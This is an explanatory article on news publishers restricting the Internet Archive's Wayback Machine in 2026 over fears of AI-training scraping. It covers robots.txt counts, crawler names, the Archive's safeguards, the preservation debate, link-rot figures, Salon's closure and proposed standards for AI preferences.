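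heise online's *Fighting AI training* describes the change since January as an increase of more than 50 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the two counts used different methods. In May, Deck and Tameez added three crawler names, Heritrix and two variants of it, after confirming that they belonged to the Archive. A site that had disallowed only Heritrix for years would have been missing from the January count and present in the May one. They also checked some robots.txt files outside Welsh's database, and those sites may have had their rules in place before January too. So the 141 additions are a mixture of new restrictions and old ones that the first count missed, and the totals give no way to separate them.

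If none of the additions belonged to USA Today Co., the number of sites outside the company that restricted the archive rose from about 31 to about 172. Even if better detection explains much of that increase, USA Today Co. was no longer responsible for most of the restrictions.

Both counts would also miss a publisher that used only a hard block, or only the measures The Guardian chose. A robots.txt rule is a request, so Deck and Tameez wrote only that the large chains were "at least attempting to limit" the Archive's access. The headline of Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) presented these attempts as actual blocking.

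The Archive appears to be respecting the recent blocks despite its 2017 announcement about robots.txt, according to heise online, which gave El País and Le Monde as examples. Le Monde is a poor test, however, because its servers turn away almost all unlicensed bots, whether or not they obey robots.txt.

The Internet Archive's reading list on the dispute, as updated on 26 June 2026, still had the May total as its latest count.

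### Crawlers that the Archive does not run

Some of these rules name the wrong crawler. Mark Graham told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine does not use ia_archiver, ia_archiverbot or ia_archiver-web.archive.org. If a newspaper's robots.txt file disallows only ia_archiverbot, the rule does not apply to archive.org_bot, which can keep saving the newspaper's pages.

One widely circulated figure comes from Originality AI, a startup that makes software to detect AI-written text. It found 23 major news publications blocking ia_archiverbot, which The Next Web called the Archive's main crawler for the Wayback Machine. Sandlin (2026) still repeated the number in June, in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*, after Graham had said the name was not the Archive's.

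| Name in robots.txt | Whose crawler it is | Count that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| archive.org_bot | The Archive's current crawler | Nieman Lab, January and May |
| Archive-It | The Archive's subscription service | Nieman Lab, January and May |
| Special_archiver | The Archive's, according to Dark Visitors | Nieman Lab, January and May |
| Heritrix and two variants | The Archive's, according to Nieman Lab | Nieman Lab, May only |
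| ia_archiver-web.archive.org | Not used by the Wayback Machine, according to Graham | Nieman Lab, January and May |
| ia_archiverbot | Not used by the Wayback Machine, according to Graham | Originality AI |
| ia_archiver | Alexa Internet's, until it closed in 2022 | Neither |

Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's*, described the 23 organisations as among Nieman Lab's 241 sites. The two groups may overlap considerably, but the studies looked for different crawler names, so the smaller is not simply a subset of the larger. The figure of 23 shows only how many major publications disallowed a crawler that the Archive says it doesn't run, though some of them, including the Times, keep the Archive out by other means.

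Deck and Tameez knowingly kept one of the disowned names, ia_archiver-web.archive.org, in their May count. They reasoned that publishers who disallow it believe they are disallowing the Archive. Including it therefore gives a fair measure of what publishers want, but a weaker measure of what the Archive can save. The effect on the January total is small because USA Today Co.'s papers also disallow archive.org_bot, so at most about 31 of the 241 sites could have been counted for the wrong name alone.

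### USA Today's investigation of immigration detention

In April 2026 USA Today published an investigation of detention by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that drew on Wayback Machine data. The reporters' employer, USA Today Co., had already barred the archive from its own sites with robots.txt rules added in 2025. Barrientos reversed this order in *Journalism's Suicide Pact*, writing that the paper published the investigation and "then blocked that same tool".

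Congress requires ICE to publish detention figures every two weeks, but the agency had taken 27 days on average in 2026, according to a USA Today analysis in another article from that month, which Bangor Daily News (2026) carried. Reporters covering this subject might need dated snapshots to establish when an agency posted its figures, or to recover old ones that it has since replaced. The article does not mention the Wayback Machine and may be separate from the investigation.

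USA Today Co. used robots.txt to keep the Archive away, which ICE could not have done because the Archive ignores robots.txt on US government sites. The company could fairly argue that government statistics belong to the public, while its articles are a product it has to sell. That is a good reason to charge AI companies for the articles, but it is less help to a reporter at another paper who needs to check what the Des Moines Register originally published.

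## The Internet Archive's response and the argument over preservation in 2026

Mark Graham answered the publishers in a Techdirt article on 17 February 2026, three weeks after Nieman Lab reported the restrictions. He called their concerns "understandable, but unfounded". He wrote that the Archive spends considerable time and effort preventing large-scale commercial scraping, and that blocking libraries would seriously harm the public record. The Archive repeated much of this in a help-page FAQ first published in May.

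### The Archive's safeguards

Graham listed three measures: rate limiting, which caps how fast one visitor can request pages; filtering, which turns away unwanted traffic; and monitoring for new patterns of scraping. In May, Deck and Tameez reported that the Archive also limits bulk downloads and works with vendors such as Cloudflare, which screens traffic for websites, to monitor bots. Graham also pointed them to the Archive's terms of use, which permit use of its collections only for scholarship or research.

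These measures make mass copying slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but they can't rule it out or recover text that somebody has already copied. They mostly detect high volumes of requests, so a scraper can still evade them by spreading its requests over many addresses. The terms of use rely on the word "research", which is loose enough that AI companies use it for much of what they do. If a company broke the terms, the Archive would probably have to enforce them, because the newspaper whose articles the company took is not a party to them.

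Graham conceded that "systems can always be improved" and said the Archive was working with publishers on technical solutions. He gave no figures for how much scraping the Archive detects or blocks. Even rough estimates would help publishers judge the risk.

He called the concerns "unfounded" because, as The Next Web reported his argument, the danger comes from AI companies reading archived pages through the Archive's interfaces, which the Archive controls, and not from the crawling itself. This is accurate, but it doesn't help a publisher much, because the publisher has no control over those interfaces. The one thing it can do alone is stop the crawl, so that the Archive never captures articles that could later leak from it.

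The FAQ has a weaker argument. After quoting Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, the Internet Archive writes that "those concerns are unfounded, explains journalist Andrew Deck". Deck had said only that the publishers lacked direct evidence of scraping. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt claims that scraping has certainly happened, but it does not show that the risk is small. Publishers would have trouble finding such evidence because a scraper that visits the Archive leaves traces in the Archive's server logs rather than the publishers'.

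Even some of the Archive's sympathisers assume that AI companies use it. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, told Nieman Lab that people widely see Common Crawl and the Archive as "the 'good guys'", and that "the bad guys" such as OpenAI use them. He was speaking of both organisations and offered no evidence specific to the Archive.

### The case against blocking

In March, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made the fullest case against the blocks in an essay published on Techdirt as *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026). Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, had made a similar argument in February. He called the blocking "an overreaction to a problem that probably isn't really a problem" in a podcast summarised in the Open Access Tracking Project's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026).

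Working journalists joined in through Fight for the Future, a digital-rights campaign group. Their statement is mainly a letter of thanks to the Archive, though accounts often describe it as a petition against blocking. More than 100 journalists had signed by mid-April, according to Fight for the Future's *100+ Journalists Applaud the Internet Archive's Role In Preserving the Public Record* (2026), and 275 by early June. In a separate petition, open to anyone, signers ask The Atlantic, The New York Times and USA Today to let the Wayback Machine keep saving their stories. It had over 20,000 names by 9 June, according to the group's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026).

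Masnick and Mullin argue that blocking the Archive will not stop AI companies. A company that wants a newspaper's articles can still scrape the newspaper's own site, under a false name if necessary. A publisher could reply that it is trying to stop direct scraping too, and that guarding its site does little good if a free copy is available elsewhere. The bigger weakness of blocking the Archive's crawler is that earlier snapshots stay public, and a company training a model would probably value twenty years of old articles more than the latest month's.

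Mullin also wrote that publishers who shut out the Archive are "erasing the historical record". Most of the blocks don't literally erase anything, since they only refuse a crawler. His point about permanence is much stronger, because if no crawler saved a newspaper's front page on a particular morning, nobody can go back and save it later. The newspaper and the databases that license its articles may have kept the text, but neither has to keep wording that an editor replaced without notice. A reader who suspects such a change also needs a copy that the newspaper doesn't control.

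Publishers do not always keep good archives, even for their own use. Graham recalled on the podcast that an unnamed senior researcher at The New York Times had thanked him for material that the paper's staff "can't even find in our own archives". His account is anecdotal, but it fits what is known about how often pages disappear from sites that are still running.

The journalists' testimony is impressive, but less of it is relevant to the blocks than the campaign implies. Bozorgmehr Sharafedin used the Archive at Reuters in 2022 to uncover a defunct system that the CIA had used to communicate with informants in Iran. Brishti Basu used a snapshot to prove that the Vancouver police had rewritten a press release after she reported on it. Both cases show the value of the Wayback Machine, but they depended on pages that weren't news articles, and a newspaper's block doesn't affect such pages.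 Steve Rhodes's example is more relevant. He was online editor of the San Francisco Bay Guardian, which later shut down, and he says many of its web-only stories survive only in the Wayback Machine. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few working newsrooms, gave a similar account of the defunct local outlets whose coverage he relies on.

The loss would also affect Wikipedia. The EFF says Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles, while Fight for the Future counts nearly 5 million news references. Both numbers come from Archive staff, and they may differ because several Wikipedia pages can cite the same article.

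Finally, Mullin argued that disputes over AI training belong in court and that the law already protects web archiving. He cited the precedent of Google copying entire books to build a searchable database. Courts held that this was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The comparison is imperfect, because a search index helps people find a work while the Wayback Machine shows them the whole page. Even if Mullin is right about the law, fair use would protect the Archive from liability for making copies but would not require a newspaper to give it access. The EFF is also advising publishers to rely on lawsuits that it thinks they may well deserve to lose, since it sees "a strong case" that AI training is itself fair use.

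The campaigners' account of the publishers' motives is less well supported. Lia Holland of Fight for the Future suspected that publishers want to package their articles for sale to AI companies, but said in an interview that she could "only speculate" (Jackson, 2026, *The Wayback Machine Has Been the Best Archive*). In a press release, her group called the risk of AI training through the Wayback Machine "purely theoretical". That is an overstatement, because Google's C4 dataset contained text from archived pages.

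### The publishers' answer

Publishers can show that a free copy costs them money without proving that anyone has scraped it. A company negotiating for a newspaper's back catalogue will offer less if it can get much of the same text from the Archive. As an example of what a catalogue can sell for, Stuff (2026) reports that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to more than 3,000 journals for US$10 million. Because the deal was non-exclusive, the publisher can sell the same access again, but only to buyers who have not found it for free elsewhere.

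Stuff notes that members of the public have used the Wayback Machine to get around newspaper paywalls. In their letter, the journalists praise the Archive because it "does not engage in paywall circumvention". Both can be true. The Archive's crawler doesn't log in or break through anything, but some paywalls let new visitors read a few articles before they have to pay. If a newspaper's server sends the crawler a full article this way, anyone can then read it in the snapshot. Holland complained that people confuse the Wayback Machine with archive.is, a site they use specifically to get around paywalls. The complaint is fair, but a subscription manager has reason to worry about either site.

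The advice to go to court also has a practical problem. The Next Web observed that publishers such as the Times have sued, and inferred that they find the courts too slow to rely on alone. Litigation over AI and news was still under way on 30 October 2026, when a group of publishers, unions and advocacy groups filed a brief arguing that unpaid use of news by AI companies threatens community journalism, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026). The brief targets AI companies, not the Archive. A small newspaper could hardly afford to sue OpenAI, but it can add two lines to a robots.txt file in a minute.

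The publishers' best argument may be that a newspaper can disallow an AI crawler on its own site, but the Archive doesn't apply that rule to its copies, as Pixel Envy pointed out. The Archive's safeguards don't address this. Graham's measures are directed at "abusive access", and a crawler that identifies itself and keeps within the rate limits isn't obviously abusive. If the Archive applied each site's rules to its copies, as some critics suggested after Reddit's block, it would at least answer the complaint that archiving bypasses a publisher's stated wishes.

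Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, doubts that AI is the root of the dispute. She told Nieman Lab that people have had the same quarrel with the Archive since it began, and described it as an old-school organisation that thinks information should be free. The history mostly supports her. Owners were asking the Archive to remove pages by 2002, and the Times tried to keep it out before ChatGPT existed. But few news publishers tried to do so until AI companies began paying for text, so that change matters too. If Broussard is right, better defences against scraping would satisfy some publishers, such as The Guardian, but do little for those that object to free copies in general.

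### How many pages disappear

Campaigners on the Archive's side lean heavily on two statistics, and they often get one of them wrong.

The Pew Research Center (2024) took random samples of web addresses collected by Common Crawl and checked in October 2023 whether the pages still worked. Of the pages that existed in 2013, 38 per cent were gone, compared with 8 per cent of those from 2023 and about a quarter of those from the whole period from 2013 to 2023. In most cases, someone had deleted a single page from a site that still worked, according to Pew's summary in *New Report From Pew Research* (Price, 2024). An old article is therefore at risk even if its publisher stays in business.

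Pew did not check whether web archives held copies of the lost pages. Sawood Alam, research lead for the Wayback Machine, obtained Pew's data and looked up the addresses. He described the results in the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), which opens by claiming that the Wayback Machine has rescued "roughly 15% of those otherwise dead pages". The FAQ and Fight for the Future both repeat this claim, but Alam's analysis later in the piece indicates that the figure is a share of *all* the pages from 2013. About 38 per cent of the pages sampled from that year were dead, and the Wayback Machine held about 38 per cent of those, so the rescued pages made up 0.38 × 0.38, or about 14 to 15 per cent, of the 2013 sample. A slide in *Lost, But Preserved* (Alam, 2025) confirms this reading.

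Out of every 100 pages from 2013, 62 were still online, about 15 survived only in the Wayback Machine, and about 23 were in neither place. The Archive mistakenly understated its own effectiveness by more than half.

| Sample that Alam checked | Dead, as share of all pages | Rescued, as share of all pages | Rescued, as share of dead pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew's general pages from 2013 | 38% | about 15% | about 38% |
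| Pew's general pages, 2013–2023 | 27% | 13% | about half |
| All of Pew's pages, 2013–2023 | 26% | 16% | about 60% |
| Outside links in New York Times articles from 2013 | 40% | 38% | about 95% |

The higher rescue rates should be treated with some caution. The Archive has added recent Common Crawl data to the Wayback Machine, and Pew drew its sample largely from Common Crawl, so almost every dead page from the last three years was bound to be there, as Alam acknowledges. He also warns about the Times figure, because he could collect links only from Times articles the Archive had already saved, and the pages they linked to were more likely to have been saved too. The 2013 row probably gives the fairest estimate.

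These figures suggest that a publisher blocking the Archive should expect a substantial share of its articles to become unreachable within ten years, unless it maintains them better than most site owners do. They don't measure the losses the recent blocks will cause, though. They cover many kinds of page, and Alam gives no separate rescue rate for news.

### Salon's closure

Salon, one of the first online magazines, announced on 5 November 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. A week later the Archive said that more than 250,000 Salon articles were available through the Wayback Machine. The crawls go back nearly three decades and cover three successive addresses, salon1999.com, salonmag.com and salon.com, according to the Archive's post (quoted in Tsai, *Goodbye, Salon*, 2026). The Archive also launched an experimental search page, Salon Explorer, where readers can look up the work of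 more than 20,000 writers by name, year or keyword (*Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine*, 2026).

Salon's articles are still online, and the company told the Associated Press that it had no immediate plans to take its archives down (Anthony and Noveck, 2026, *Online magazine Salon, an early staple of internet discourse*). But someone must keep paying for the hosting and the domain name, and the closure affected all 19 full-time employees the company mentioned. If salon.com goes offline in a few years, readers will still have the snapshots. Other outlets have given less warning. The Hong Kong news site Stand News shut down after a police raid in December 2021 and replaced its main site with a closure notice.

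The type of block greatly affects what readers can still find after a publication closes. If Salon had blocked the Archive's crawler in late 2025, as the Times did, the earlier snapshots would have stayed available, and the gap would have covered roughly the magazine's last year, or some 8,000 articles at its average rate. A playback exclusion like the Des Moines Register's would have hidden all 250,000 articles.

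Salon Explorer also illustrates the publishers' worry. Its index by writer, year and keyword is very useful to historians, but it is also close to the "readily available, structured databases of content" that The Guardian's Robert Hahn said AI companies were looking for. A magazine that has closed has less to lose from this than one that still hopes to sell its archive.

### Compromises in use and compromises on paper

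The Guardian's arrangement is the most developed compromise in use. The newspaper keeps its articles from public view in the Wayback Machine but does not block the Archive's crawler, according to a summary of WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). If the Archive keeps storing the articles, it can open them later, perhaps after The Guardian has closed or the articles have lost their commercial value. This addresses the fear of scraping and avoids a permanent gap in the archive. But it does little for a reporter who wants to check this week whether The Guardian has changed a story, and it does not settle when the articles would be reopened.

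A delay might serve that reporter better. One reader commenting on a repost of Techdirt's article suggested that Congress let the Library of Congress require news outlets to deposit their stories, which the library would hold for perhaps 30 days and then publish in a form nobody can alter. Thirty days would protect much of a newspaper's subscription income, since most people want news the day it comes out, and it would make the copies useless to a chatbot answering questions about current events. It would barely affect a company training a model, which can wait a month. The delay would have to last for years to protect the value of a back catalogue.

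The Archive is also working with the journalism school Poynter Institute and the association Investigative Reporters and Editors to train newsrooms to preserve their own work. The programme, Today's News for Tomorrow, runs on a $1 million grant that the Internet Archive (2025) announced in July 2025, a month before Reddit's block, so it wasn't designed to appease publishers. Poynter (2025) said it would train 300 news organisations during 2026 and 2027, with free access to preservation tools. The first group had 33 outlets. The training could prevent many accidental losses, especially at small papers that have never had an archivist. But a newspaper that holds the only copy of its articles can still change them unnoticed, so the programme can't replace an independent archive.

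The partners held a national summit in Maryland on preserving local news on 17 June 2026 and later published a report on it, according to the Internet Archive. The report appears to be their latest joint step. Graham had said in May that the Archive was talking to many publishers, but no deal to restore its access to the Times, USA Today Co. or Reddit seems to have become public by early December.

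Two proposed technical standards could eventually make some of the blocking unnecessary. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft vocabulary for AI preferences would let a publisher allow archiving and object to training in the same file. To stop AI companies from scraping the publisher's pages through the Archive, the Archive would have to repeat the preference whenever it served a copy, and the companies would have to respect it. A second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on ways for a crawler to prove its identity cryptographically. A newspaper could then admit the Archive's crawler and block impostors, and the Archive could check the identity of bots that read its copies.

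The EFF, which wants publishers to readmit the Archive, opposes much of this work. Tori Noble argued in Techdirt in June that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries and give site owners a veto over lawful uses of public pages. She was more worried about Web Bot Auth. She supported its aim of protecting sites from bots that overload them, but thought reliable identification would make it easy for sites to admit only approved crawlers and charge them for entry. She argued that this would shut out researchers, archivists and startups that couldn't pay.

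Her objection is reasonable, since a tool that lets a newspaper recognise the Archive also lets it block the Archive more effectively. But the Times already blocks the Archive without any new standard. A publisher that wants to keep out AI companies but stay in the historical record currently has no reliable way to tell crawlers apart, and Noble's article offers no alternative.
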